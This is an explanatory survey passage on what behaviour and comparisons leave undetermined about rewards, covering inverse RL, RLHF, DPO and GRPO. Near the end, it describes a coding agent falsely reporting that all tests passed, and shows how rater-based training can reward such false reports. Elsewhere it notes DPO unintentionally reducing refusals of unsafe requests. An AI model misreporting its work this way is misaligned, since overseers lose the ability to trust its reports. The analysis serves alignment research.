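- With the original reward, the café road is now worth 2 + 0.9·(0.2·10 + 0.8·5) = 7.4. The park road is still worth 8.5, so it is better.
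- With the shaped reward, the café road is worth 11 + 0.9·(0.2·0 + 0.8·15) = 21.8, so a machine that plans with this reward would choose it.

The full formula, which includes the next state, avoids this. It gives a diverted walk a first-step reward of 2 − 9 = −7 instead of 11, and the value of the café road is 7.4 again.

In *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, Kang (2026) traces this ambiguity to econometrics, where researchers infer preferences from choices using essentially the same model. Magnac and Thesmar proved in 2002 that shaping is the only remaining ambiguity in the reward if one knows the dynamics, the discount and the exact choice probabilities. Econometricians usually remove it by assuming they know the reward for one *anchor action* in every state. In a well-known study of when to replace bus engines, the anchor action was replacing the engine.

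Suppose the analyst knows that the commuter's walk to the café is worth 2, the last leg from the café 10, and the last leg from the park 5. The café path is then worth 11. Odds of 92 to 8 imply a gap of about 2.5, so the park path is worth 8.5 and the walk to the park is worth 8.5 − 4.5 = 4. The commuter's behaviour reveals only the gap, so the value of 4 also depends on the analyst's assumptions.

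Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is designed to learn the split between reward and potential instead of assuming it. It trains a classifier to distinguish the expert's steps from those of the current policy. Kang shows that even perfect training gives only the logarithm of the expert's action probabilities, which we could have estimated directly. Recovering the reward from this requires that the reward depend only on the state, the dynamics be deterministic, the states be sufficiently connected, and the data cover them.

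### What each kind of data leaves open

If the reward may depend on the next state, behaviour also doesn't reveal how reward is divided among the possible next states. Suppose a tourist boards a bus that is equally likely to go to a museum or a market. The average reward is 5 whether the museum gives 10 and the market 0, or the reverse. The decision to board depends only on this average. Skalse and colleagues use the term *S′-redistribution* for a change that moves reward between the possible next states but preserves the average for each state and action. Such a change can also alter the reward of impossible steps in any way.

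They worked out what remains open for many kinds of data, assuming an unlimited amount of it from one known environment:

| Data | What they leave open |
|---|---|
| Q-function (the value of every action in every state) | S′-redistribution |
| Noisily rational policy | S′-redistribution and potential shaping |
| Optimal policy that uses every optimal action | Any change that keeps the same actions optimal |
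| Noisy comparisons of path fragments | Rewards of impossible steps |
| Noisy comparisons of complete paths | Shaping with equal potential at all starting states, and rewards of unreachable steps |
| Noiseless comparisons of path fragments | At least the scale of the reward; in some environments, everything except the order of the rewards and which of them are zero; also rewards of impossible steps |
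| Noiseless comparisons of complete paths | At least the scale, the same shaping as for noisy comparisons, and rewards of unreachable steps |

An optimal policy reveals very little. A commuter who always takes the café path might prefer it by 2.5 or by 0.001.

Asking the commuter to compare fragments of a trip can reveal which reward they have, even though both rewards lead to the same behaviour. A noisily rational person choosing between just the walk to the café and just the walk to the park would pick the café 12% of the time under the original reward (2 against 4) and almost every time under the shaped reward (11 against −5).

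It may seem odd that noisy comparisons reveal more than noiseless ones. In the usual model, which also underlies most reward models for language models, a person chooses between paths with values G₁ and G₂ so that

ln(odds of choosing the second) = β·(G₂ − G₁).

With β = 1, a person chooses the better path 92% of the time when the gap is 2.5 and 62% of the time when it is 0.5, so we can infer the size of the gap from how often they make mistakes. Comparing a single step with an empty path, which has a value of zero, gives the reward of that step. A person who never makes mistakes would choose the better path every time at either gap, so we could infer only which path is better.

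Skalse and colleagues caution that this depends heavily on the exact form of the noise and on seeing each comparison many times. It also requires knowing β, because doubling β and halving all the rewards does not affect the choices.

Knowing only the order of the rewards can be a problem even in the original environment. Suppose one action gives a reward of 10 or 0 with equal probability, another always gives 4, and the episode then ends. Noiseless comparisons would rank 10 above 4 and 4 above 0. Replacing the 10 with a 5 would leave that ranking unchanged but lower the first action's expected reward from 5 to 2.5, making the second action the better choice.

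Most of the other data in the table are enough to find an optimal policy, so their ambiguity is harmless for that purpose as long as the environment stays the same.

### How a change of environment exposes the ambiguity

Now suppose the bus company changes the route so that 90% of buses go to the museum and 10% to the market. Boarding is then worth 9 under the reward (10, 0) and 1 under the reward (0, 10). If staying at the hotel is worth 4, boarding is now better under the first reward and staying is better under the second, whereas before the change the same choice was better under both.

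Skalse and colleagues prove a general theorem about such cases. Take any true reward, any old and new dynamics, and any list of target numbers L(s, a). Then some reward has the same averages as the true one under the old dynamics, but has an average of exactly L(s, a) under the new dynamics wherever the two differ. For the bus, the proof amounts to solving two equations for the museum reward x and the market reward y:

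0.5·x + 0.5·y = 5

0.9·x + 0.1·y = L.

These have a solution for every L. Setting x = 123.75 and y = −113.75 makes boarding worth 100 on the new route. The theorem applies to all data computable from the Q-function, including optimal and noisily rational behaviour. It does not apply to comparisons of individual paths, since a tourist can compare a trip to the museum with a trip to the market.

The theorem is less alarming if rewards have a limited range. Suppose the new route is 51% museum and 49% market. Making boarding worth 100 would take rewards of 4,755 for the museum and −4,745 for the market. If both rewards must lie between 0 and 10, boarding is worth between 4.9 and 5.1, and the ambiguity hardly matters. The theorem therefore shows that the data alone cannot guarantee a small error, but it does not show that a small change in the environment usually causes a large one.

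It also relies on rewards that depend on the next state. If the reward depends only on the state and the action, S′-redistribution disappears. But the problem may remain, because one could treat the museum and the market as states with rewards of their own. Potential shaping can then raise one reward and lower the other without affecting the decision to board, and the roadworks example showed that such shaping need not transfer either.

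### Choosing where to watch

Knowing which rewards the data cannot distinguish helps researchers choose what data to collect. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two kinds of data reduces the ambiguity if each rules out rewards that the other does not. They suggest using several environments because most kinds of data leave similar ambiguities within a single one.

For example, during the roadworks, a commuter with the original reward would take the café road on about 25% of days, while one with the shaped reward would take it almost every day. Watching the commuter for a few weeks of roadworks would therefore show which reward they have, even though years of watching their ordinary commute could not.

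*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier proofs that an expert's behaviour in as few as two sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity about the reward. More demonstrations in the same environment only improve estimates of what that environment can reveal. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2026) proves that the squared error falls in proportion to 1/n after n demonstrations, but its measure of error ignores differences between rewards that do not affect the expert's behaviour.

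Villin and colleagues let the learner choose the environment for each demonstration. This makes sense when changing the environment is cheap and the expert's time is expensive, as when a robotics laboratory can easily move objects around but needs a skilled operator for every demonstration. The method works as follows:

1. For each available environment, calculate how strongly the expert's behaviour would respond to each possible change in the reward. A change with no response, such as shaping, is invisible there.
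2. Cycle through all the environments until the estimate of the reward is roughly right.
3. From then on, choose the environment that reveals most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain.

The same reward changes are invisible in behaviour whatever the true reward is, so the learner can work out which ones they are before seeing any demonstration. We can therefore use symmetry analysis here to predict the failure and decide what to do about it.

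In simulations, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. In one test with 100 random mazes, a version that skipped step 2, which the proofs require, did as well with 20 demonstrations as cycling through the mazes did with 100. The full method caught up after about 60 demonstrations. When all the environments revealed the same information, choosing between them made no difference.

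The learner often chose mazes with no route to any goal. In these mazes the simulated expert wanders at random, which shows that all reachable squares are equally good.

The method can learn only what at least one of the available environments reveals, and Villin and colleagues prove a bound on the error this limit may cause in other environments. They tested the method only in small environments, with rewards that were linear in known features and simulated experts who followed the assumed model exactly.

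Sometimes nobody can collect more data. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) sorts existing methods by how they choose among the rewards that fit the data. For the 90-to-10 bus route, suppose each reward is between 0 and 10 and the two average 5, so boarding is worth between 1 and 9 and staying is worth 4.

- A "best-case" method uses any reward that fits. If it happens to use (0, 10), it advises staying.
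- A "worst-case" method minimises the largest possible loss. Boarding could lose 3 and staying could lose 5, so it advises boarding.
- An "on-average" method weights all the rewards that fit. With equal weights, boarding is worth 5 on average, so it also advises boarding.

Lazzati and Metelli prefer averages, but they show that equal weights make some policies more likely than others before any expert behaviour is observed. They propose weights that avoid this. In all these methods, the designer explicitly chooses how to break ties instead of leaving the choice to the model's initial parameters or architecture.

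### When the person's reasoning is also unknown

So far, the analyst has known how the person turns wants into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop this assumption. They call the process that turns a reward into a policy a *planner*. It includes all of a person's biases and mistakes. The analyst has to find both the planner p and the reward R from the policy π = p(R). Their argument has six steps:

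1. Suppose the analyst knows the policy perfectly, so that more observation would teach nothing new.
2. Every reward fits this policy, because some planner produces π whatever reward it receives.
3. In particular, any planner p has an *anti-planner* −p, which does with a reward R what p would do with −R. The anti-planner with reward −R therefore behaves exactly like p with reward R.
4. The analyst might prefer the simplest pair, meaning the one with the shortest computer program. But turning (p, R) into (−p, −R) only takes two minus signs, so the programs have nearly the same length.
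5. Some useless pairs are also about as simple as any pair can be. One combines a planner that always produces π with a reward of zero everywhere. Another combines a planner that maximises the immediate reward with a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else. Both need little more than a program for π, and every pair that fits has to contain enough information to produce π.
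6. The pair that people would consider reasonable is probably more complex, because it has to specify exactly which actions are mistakes and how large they are.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that neither behaviour nor simplicity is enough to infer what a person wants. The analyst also needs *normative assumptions*, which are assumptions about what people value or what counts as rational. They compare this to David Hume's argument that one cannot derive what ought to be from what is.

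Negating every reward and replacing the planner with an anti-planner leaves the predicted behaviour exactly the same. This symmetry is like the one that turns a truth probe into a falsehood probe when all its signs change. The commuter might value the café path at 11 and the park path at 8.5 and usually choose the better one, or value them at −11 and −8.5 and usually choose the worse one. A machine that accepted the second account would try to keep the commuter away from the café. Watching the commuter in other environments may not help, because the anti-planner can imitate the planner in all of them.

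The first three steps are hard to dispute, but simplicity is a more difficult matter. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit of program halves a hypothesis's probability, so pairs of nearly the same length can still differ greatly in probability. A difference of only ten bits would favour the shorter pair by about 1,000 to 1. But the argument does not show that the right pair is the shorter one, and which pair is shorter may depend on the programming language.

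The weakest step is the claim that the reasonable pair is more complex than the useless ones, which Armstrong and Mindermann present as a conjecture and support informally. For example, irrelevant numbers affect how much people will pay for goods, and a full account of this effect would have to explain why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. People also disagree, within and between cultures, about which choices are rational, and nobody has found a simple way to infer people's wants from their behaviour.

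However, these points show only that the reasonable pair is complex, and the policy is complex too. The shortest program for a person's behaviour might represent the person's wants and then plan, mistakes included. In that case the reasonable pair would be about as short as the useless ones, which must contain a program for the same behaviour.

The argument may also be too strong, because similar reasoning would count against physicists' preference for simple laws, which has had some success. A law that simply lists every event would also "explain" the history of the universe. But a physicist who wants only to predict events can use any description that predicts them correctly, while someone who wants to help a person needs the right division between that person's wants and mistakes, even if every division predicts the same behaviour.

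People constantly judge what others want, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann take this as evidence that people share normative assumptions, and they hope that a few such assumptions will be enough. Assuming that people usually act in their own interest would rule out the anti-planner, but it would not determine whether someone who keeps postponing a medical appointment is making a mistake or does not want to go.

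### A wrong model of the person

Most IRL methods avoid this problem by assuming a simple planner, such as an optimal or noisily rational one. These models are certainly wrong to some degree, and the behaviour they simulate is detectably different from human behaviour. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) examines which errors in the model are harmless.

Let f be the assumed model and g the true one, each of which turns a reward into a policy. The method is given g(R) and searches for a reward R_h with f(R_h) = g(R). Skalse and Abate count R_h as good enough if it ranks all policies in the same order as R. They prove that this holds exactly when the two rewards differ only by potential shaping, S′-redistribution and multiplication by a positive number. So an error in the model is harmless if the person behaves exactly as the assumed model would with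 a reward changed in one of these ways.

A wrong value of β passes this test. If the commuter's true β is 2 and the analyst assumes 1, the analyst will infer a gap of 5 between the paths instead of 2.5, which doubles the reward but leaves the ranking the same.

A wrong discount can fail it. Suppose the true discount is 0.9, but the analyst assumes 0.8 and learns these rewards:

| | First leg | Last leg | Value with γ = 0.8 | Value with γ = 0.9 |
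|---|---|---|---|---|
| Café path | 26.5 | 0 | 26.5 | 26.5 |
| Park path | 0 | 30 | 24 | 27 |

With the assumed discount, the gap is 2.5, so the rewards fit the commuter's behaviour perfectly, but with the true discount they rank the park first. A smaller error in the discount could have the same effect if the rewards were larger.

Skalse and Abate's first analysis could not distinguish small errors from large ones, so they introduced a graded version in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024). They remove shaping, redistribution and scale from two rewards, then measure the distance that remains. Without the first step, the distance would be misleading, because a reward and its double can be far apart and rank all policies alike, while a tiny reward and its negative are close together and rank them in opposite orders. The resulting distance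 is 0 if two rewards rank all policies alike and 1, the maximum, if one is the negative of the other. An assumed model is *ε-robust* to a given error if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. Skalse and Abate conclude that even a very mild error in the model can lead to a very large error in the reward.

This result shows only that the problem can occur, and a rule for choosing among rewards that fit the behaviour equally well may prevent it. The rewards in the discount example fit the behaviour only because the last legs differ by 30, so a method that preferred small rewards would not choose them. Villin and colleagues limit the size of the rewards and measure how much value the learned policy loses. They prove that their guarantees still hold when the expert departs from the assumed model, with an added error proportional to the expert's suboptimality.

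## What comparisons between responses leave out

Developers of language models can ask people what they want instead of inferring it from behaviour alone. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), a rater sees a prompt and two responses and picks the better one. A reward model learns scores that fit these choices, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce high-scoring responses. A penalty on the KL divergence keeps the language model close to a *reference model*, usually the same model before this training.

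### Scores without a zero point

Most reward models assume that raters make the same kind of noisy comparisons as the commuter, a rule known as the Bradley–Terry model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, a rater prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability

σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)),

where σ again squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Only the difference between the scores matters:

| Scores | Difference | Predicted preference for the first | Natural reading |
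|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 2 | 88% | One is better |
| (102, 100) | 2 | 88% | Both are good |
| (−98, −100) | 2 | 88% | Both are bad |

Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so we can add a different constant f(x) to the scores for each prompt x without changing any predicted preference. Comparisons of complete paths from a single starting state leave a similar constant undetermined. Letting raters declare a tie does not determine f(x), because they can declare one between two excellent responses or between two terrible ones.

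*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) proves that this shift is harmless for ordinary RLHF, since rewards that differ only by a function of the prompt, f(x), have the same optimal policy. The shift can do harm if someone reuses the scores for another purpose. Suppose a company passes a question to a human expert whenever the best response scores below zero. The scores (2, 0) and (−98, −100) fit the same data, but only the second pair sends the question to the expert. To break the shift symmetry, raters would have to judge each response individually, or compare responses with an option whose value the designer fixes for every prompt, like the anchor action in econometrics.

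### Training without a reward model

*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), the method that paper introduced, uses the shift symmetry to avoid training a separate reward model. If β is the strength of the penalty and π_ref is the reference model, the best policy for a reward r is

π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

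r(x, y) = β·ln[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β·ln Z(x).

Z(x) is too expensive to compute, but it depends only on the prompt, so it cancels in every comparison. DPO can therefore train the language model directly on the comparisons. For a preferred response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

−ln σ(β·ln[π(y⁺|x)/π_ref(y⁺|x)] − β·ln[π(y⁻|x)/π_ref(y⁻|x)]).

*Direct Preference Optimization* groups rewards into classes whose members differ only by a function of the prompt, and DPO always uses the member with Z(x) = 1. For example, suppose a prompt has two possible responses, equally probable under the reference model, and β = 1. The scores (2, 0) and (102, 100) both become (0.57, −1.43), and in both cases the policy gives the responses probabilities of 88% and 12%. Requiring the probabilities to add up to 1 fixes the constant by convention and adds no information about whether the responses are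 good.

### When the preferred response becomes less probable

DPO often makes both responses in a pair less probable, even the preferred one, while widening the gap between them. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*. *DPO-Shift* (2025) found it on test prompts as well as training prompts.

The loss allows it, as this example with β = 1 shows:

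| | Preferred | Rejected | All other responses | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 60% | 30% | 10% | 0.69 |
| Intended result | 90% | 4.5% | 5.5% | 0.10 |
| Displacement | 6% | 0.3% | 93.7% | 0.10 |

After training, the preferred response is 20 times as probable as the rejected one in both cases, so the loss is the same. The symmetry multiplies the probabilities of these two responses by the same factor and adjusts the probabilities of the other responses so the total remains 1.

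The prompt-wide constant f(x) cannot explain displacement, since adding it to every response's score leaves the DPO policy unchanged. Displacement requires the scores of the two compared responses to shift relative to all the others. Comparisons would determine every gap between scores, and therefore every probability, if they linked all possible responses to a prompt, but a rater compares only two responses out of a vast number.

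The symmetry therefore explains why the loss does not prevent displacement, but it does not determine whether the preferred response becomes more or less probable. Razin and colleagues trace the direction of the change to the model's internal vectors. When both responses are single tokens, a training step moves the context's vector in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the other token's vector. Any other token whose vector points the same way also gains probability.

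Suppose one coordinate measures how negative a word is, with values of 2 for "No", 3 for "Never" and −2 for "Yes". If we ignore changes to the token vectors, training the model to prefer "No" to "Never" moves the context's vector by 2 − 3 = −1 along this coordinate. This changes the logits of the three words by −2, −3 and +2. "No" gains on "Never" as intended, but both logits fall while the logit of "Yes" rises.

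Razin and colleagues observed this in models trained on a single prompt, a question about whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" to "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most. When they trained Llama-3-8B to prefer "Sure" to "Yes", the probability of "Sure" fell from 0.98 to 0.39, and the words that became more likely included "No" and "Never".

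For longer responses, they derived a measure that one can compute before training. Add up the model's internal vectors over the tokens of each response, and call the sums h⁺ and h⁻. The *centred hidden embedding similarity* (CHES) is

h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖².

The researchers sorted a preference data set by CHES score, a measure of how similar the two responses in a comparison are, and trained models on subsets of 512 comparisons from different parts of the ranking. The higher the score, the more the probability of the preferred responses fell, though it rose when the scores were lowest. Two simpler measures of similarity, including how much the texts overlapped, did not predict the effect.

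Razin and colleagues used DPO to train two models to refuse unsafe requests, with pairs of responses that the models had written. In more than 70% of the pairs, both responses were refusals. Training instead lowered the refusal rate on the training prompts, from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT.

They prevented the drop by adding the ordinary fine-tuning loss, −ln π(y⁺|x), which breaks the symmetry because it depends on the preferred response's own probability. Training instead on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores raised refusal rates further. This filtering selects data for which the tie-breaker, the model's internal vectors, favours the right outcome. It leaves the symmetry in place, because the loss still depends only on the gap.

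This is unusually good evidence that we can forecast a failure by combining symmetry with a measured tie-breaker. CHES predicts how far the preferred response's probability will fall, but not which responses will replace it. Razin and colleagues say those responses are hard to describe in general.

### Rewards rescaled within each group

Many developers now train language models on numerical rewards with *group relative policy optimisation* (GRPO). For each prompt, the model writes several responses, and each response i gets an *advantage*

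Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean of the group's rewards) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards).

Training makes responses with positive advantages more probable and those with negative advantages less probable. A tiny constant in the denominator, which we can ignore, prevents division by zero.

| Rewards | Mean | Standard deviation | Advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
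| (0, 100, 100, 0) | 50 | 50 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| (−100, −99, −99, −100) | −99.5 | 0.5 | (−1, 1, 1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 1, 1) | 1 | 0 | (0, 0, 0, 0) |

The first three groups produce identical updates, and the last produces none, whether its responses are all excellent or all terrible. In general, the rewards r and a·r + b give the same advantages for any positive a and any b, even if a and b differ between groups.

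Ignoring the shift b is mostly harmless, for the same reason as in RLHF, but ignoring the scale a is not, because one network answers all prompts and improving it on one prompt can make its answers to another worse. If a designer gives 100 points for avoiding a dangerous medical error on one prompt and 1 point for avoiding a typo on another, GRPO gives the two equal weight.

Rescaling also does damage within a single prompt if rewards depend on chance. Bereket and Leskovec (2025), in *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, trained models to predict the probability of an event, with the logarithm of the probability given to the actual outcome as the reward. Suppose the event has a true probability of 0.8 and a group contains two predictions, 0.8 and 0.99:

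| | Event happens (80%) | Event doesn't happen (20%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward for 0.99 minus reward for 0.8 | +0.21 | −3.00 | −0.43 |
| Advantage of 0.99 | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The average reward is higher for 0.8 than for 0.99, as it should be. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which in a group of two leaves only the sign of the difference between the rewards. The large penalty for overconfidence then counts no more than the small gain, so GRPO reinforces 0.99.

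In a simulation by Bereket and Leskovec, GRPO pushed every prediction to the lowest or highest value allowed. They then used GRPO to train a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to predict the results of gene experiments. Its predicted probabilities differed from the observed frequencies by 0.292 on average, but by only 0.036 when they removed GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the rewards. Accuracy was almost the same (67% with the division and 68% without), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the problem. Since the two versions differed only in the division, this is strong evidence that the division caused the failure.

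Dropping the division breaks the scale symmetry but not the shift symmetry. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) examines a case where the shift matters, a bonus for responses that differ from each other. In a group of two, both responses receive the same bonus, so GRPO removes it by subtracting the mean, and dividing by the standard deviation cannot restore it. In larger groups some of the bonus survives, and the paper calculated the mix of two answers that training should settle on. A trained 9-billion-parameter model came within 0.01 of the calculated values for groups of four and eight.

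Other tests of dropping the division have had mixed results. It improved how faithfully an 8-billion-parameter Llama model expressed its uncertainty, by 0.06 on average, in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs* (2026). On school maths problems, *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) found that a 1-billion-parameter model scored 52.9% and 54.4% in two runs without the division or a separate correction for length, against 52.6% with both. The difference was about the size of the variation between runs. Maths answers are right or wrong regardless of chance, so the mechanism behind the overconfidence is absent there. (With pass-or-fail rewards, the division mainly gives extra weight to very easy and very hard prompts, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) derives.)

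These comparisons also change the size of the updates. According to *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025), dropping the division can make the advantages nearly three times smaller in groups of eight. A test at a single learning rate therefore cannot fully separate the two effects.

### How much better one response is

Binary choices already lack the information that GRPO's rescaling discards. Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no algorithm that uses only *ordinal* feedback, which says which response is better but not by how much, can always find the model that a developer would prefer. Their proof uses two models, each of which is better on one of two prompts. Two developers who agree about which response is better on each prompt, but disagree about which prompt matters more, would give identical labels but want different models.

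Choice frequencies reveal the size of the gap between the commuter's paths, but they don't always do so for responses. Whitfill and Slocum note that almost everyone would prefer a response without a spelling mistake, and the same is true of one without dangerous medical advice, so the frequencies are nearly equal even though the stakes are very different. Most data sets also contain only one judgement per pair, so they provide no frequency for each pair.

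They therefore collected *cardinal* feedback, which also measures the size of a difference. Five raters said how much they would pay to replace one response with another, for more than 25,000 pairs. The raters reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than choosing the better response. They then used a variant of DPO to train a model to match these amounts.

This breaks the symmetry that rescales each prompt's scores separately, but not the shift symmetry, because the price of an improvement is still a difference between two scores. Whitfill and Slocum prove that the remaining freedom does not affect which model is chosen, because rewards r and a·r + b(x) rank all models the same way when a is positive and the same for every prompt.

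In one experiment, the candidate models differed on only three prompts, so raters could say which whole model they preferred. The cardinal method favoured the preferred model in 90.3% of 401 cases, and ordinary DPO did so in 83.3%. In an experiment with a full language model, the two methods chose the preferred response about equally often on new pairs (51.6% and 51.1%). Weighting each pair by the amount raters would pay put the cardinal method ahead, 56.7% to 52.8%. On style, it did worse than DPO, 55.6% to 66.7%. These results fit the theory, which predicts that the cardinal method will get more of the choices that matter most to raters right, but not more choices overall.

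The raters did not actually pay, so the amounts may not match what they would give up. Whitfill and Slocum also divide each rater's amounts by that rater's standard deviation. This introduces another scale symmetry, because a rater who cared ten times as much about everything would produce the same data after the division. That suits their goal of serving one developer's preferences, but it would be a problem for anyone who wanted to weigh people's interests against each other.

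### What anonymous comparisons hide about disagreement

Preference data usually combine many people's choices without recording who made which. Suppose people rank three responses, A, B and C, in these ways:

| Population | Result for every pair | Favourite of the three |
|---|---|---|
| Half rank them A, B, C; half C, B, A | 50–50 | A 50%, C 50% |
| Half rank them B, A, C; half C, A, B | 50–50 | B 50%, C 50% |
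| Everyone chooses at random | 50–50 | One third each |

B is nobody's favourite in the first population but is the favourite of half the people in the second. No number of anonymous comparisons can reveal this difference, and a reward model will give all three responses the same score in each population.

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2025) prove the general version in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*. If half the people have a reward function and the other half have its negative, every pair splits 50–50, because σ(u) + σ(−u) = 1. This is true for any reward function, so we can't learn anything from the data about what the two halves disagree on.

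Asking each person to pick the best of three responses breaks this symmetry, as the last column of the table shows. Chidambaram and colleagues apply a 2012 theorem from econometrics, by which one such choice per person is enough to determine the whole distribution of preferences if the number of people is unlimited. The theorem holds when rewards are linear in known features, and those features vary enough and are unrelated to who is answering.

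Without such assumptions, even choices among more than two responses can leave people's rankings undetermined. Suppose half the people rank four responses A, B, C, D and the other half rank them B, A, D, C. If the last two responses in both rankings were swapped, people would choose each response as often as before from any set of two, three or four, but the people who rank A first would now prefer D to C.

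Chidambaram and colleagues tested three-way choices on simulated people who each had one of three personalities, two of which were exact opposites. Their method sorts people into types and trains a model for each type. The table shows how often the best model for each personality ranked responses correctly.

| Data | First personality | Its opposite | Third personality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choices between two | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
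| Choices among three | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Personality known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The improvement occurs where the theory predicts, in the two opposite personalities, but the results are still far from those with known personalities. Some of the gain may also come from the extra information in a three-way choice compared with a two-way choice.

Even a single pair is ambiguous, as Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, show. A 50–50 split could mean that people change their minds at random, that they have lasting and opposite views, or that they see no difference but have to choose anyway. Two further questions can tell these apart:

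| Explanation | Two people disagree | One person disagrees with their earlier answer | People abstain if allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes of mind | 50% | 50% | Never |
| Lasting disagreement | 50% | Never | Never |
| No real preference | 50% | 50% | Always |

Asking the same person twice breaks the symmetry between noise within a person and differences between people, and letting people abstain breaks the symmetry between a forced guess and a real preference. These distinctions affect whether a developer should average out noise, personalise the model for people with lasting disagreements, or ask for more information when nobody has a clear view. Saravanan and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that choosing reliably among these actions requires both repeated questions and an option to abstain. Their analysis assumes that people without a preference guess with equal probability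 and that repeated answers are independent. A rater who remembers their first answer would violate the second assumption and look more decided than they are.

### When strong preferences belong to a minority

The rater's identity is one kind of *hidden context*. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but is missing from the reward model's input. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises students on university admissions. Most of its users have high incomes and prefer responses that don't mention a grant for low-income students.

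Suppose 80% of a chatbot's users have high incomes and value a piece of information at −1, while the other 20% are low-income students who value it at +20. Its average value is 0.8·(−1) + 0.2·20 = 3.2, so the chatbot should include it. If the low-income students valued it at only +2, the average would be −0.4 and the chatbot should leave it out. If each user always picks the response they value more, 80% of choices favor the response without the information in both cases. The symmetry here changes the size of one group's values without changing which response that group prefers.

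Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average value from such comparisons. They also prove that, if raters compare all pairs equally often, standard reward models instead rank responses by *Borda count*, the average share of comparisons that a response wins against the others. According to *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025), DPO follows the same rule.

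Their remedy is a reward model that predicts a range of values for each response. They tested it on data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, without telling the model which. In one version, the responses explained 89% of the predicted variation in value for the helpfulness data alone and 77% for the harmlessness data alone. The figure fell to 53% for the combined data, which was a correct sign that the model lacked relevant information.

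They also scored pairs of responses to *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get harmful answers. A standard reward model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful response in 25.1% of cases. When responses were scored by the low end of the new model's range, this fell to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell slightly, from 68.2% to 66.2%. This method helps by detecting some disagreements and treating the disputed responses with caution. It uses the same comparisons, so it does not break the stretching symmetry. In the grant example, the same caution could count against the information, because users disagree about it.

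Even if we knew everyone's preferences, we would still have to decide how to combine them. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, point out that pooling anonymous feedback largely avoids that question. They compare rules such as maximising total welfare or limiting the harm to any group.

### When the rater sees too little

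Sometimes the rater lacks information that the model has. Suppose a coding agent reports that all tests passed, and the rater sees the report but not the log of what the agent did. If the rater thinks 90% of such reports are true, the choice depends on the average

0.9·(reward for a true report) + 0.1·(reward for a false report).

Rewards of 10 and −40, weighted 90% and 10%, average 5, and so do rewards of 5 and 5. The first pair describes someone who strongly objects to false reports and the second someone who doesn't mind them, but both people would make the same choices. The symmetry moves reward between situations that look the same to the rater without changing the weighted average, just as S′-redistribution moves reward between the places a bus might go.

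More comparisons of the same kind would not help distinguish true reports that a test passed from false ones, even if the analyst knew exactly what the rater believed. A standard reward model gives both the same score because their labels are the same. If admitting a failed test scores lower than that, training rewards false reports over honest admissions.

Showing raters the log breaks the symmetry if they can understand the log. A more suspicious rater could also break the symmetry. Someone who thinks half of such reports are false would value the report at −15 under the first pair of rewards and at 5 under the second. But using this difference would require knowing what each rater believes.

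### Features that accompany quality

A reward model can also learn the wrong reason for a preference. If better responses in the training data are always longer, the model can attribute the preference to quality, length, or any mix of the two, as with the two thermometers.

*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes CausalRM, a model meant to separate the two kinds of feature. CausalRM splits its representation of a response into two parts and calculates the reward from only the first. A penalty limits how much information the first part can hold. Another network tries to predict the raters' choices from the second part, and training removes whatever information makes that prediction possible.

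To test CausalRM, researchers added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 80% of preferred responses and 20% of rejected ones in the training data, and to 30% of both in the test data. Compared with training and testing on unaltered data, a standard reward model's accuracy fell by 11.4 percentage points, and CausalRM's fell by 1.7.

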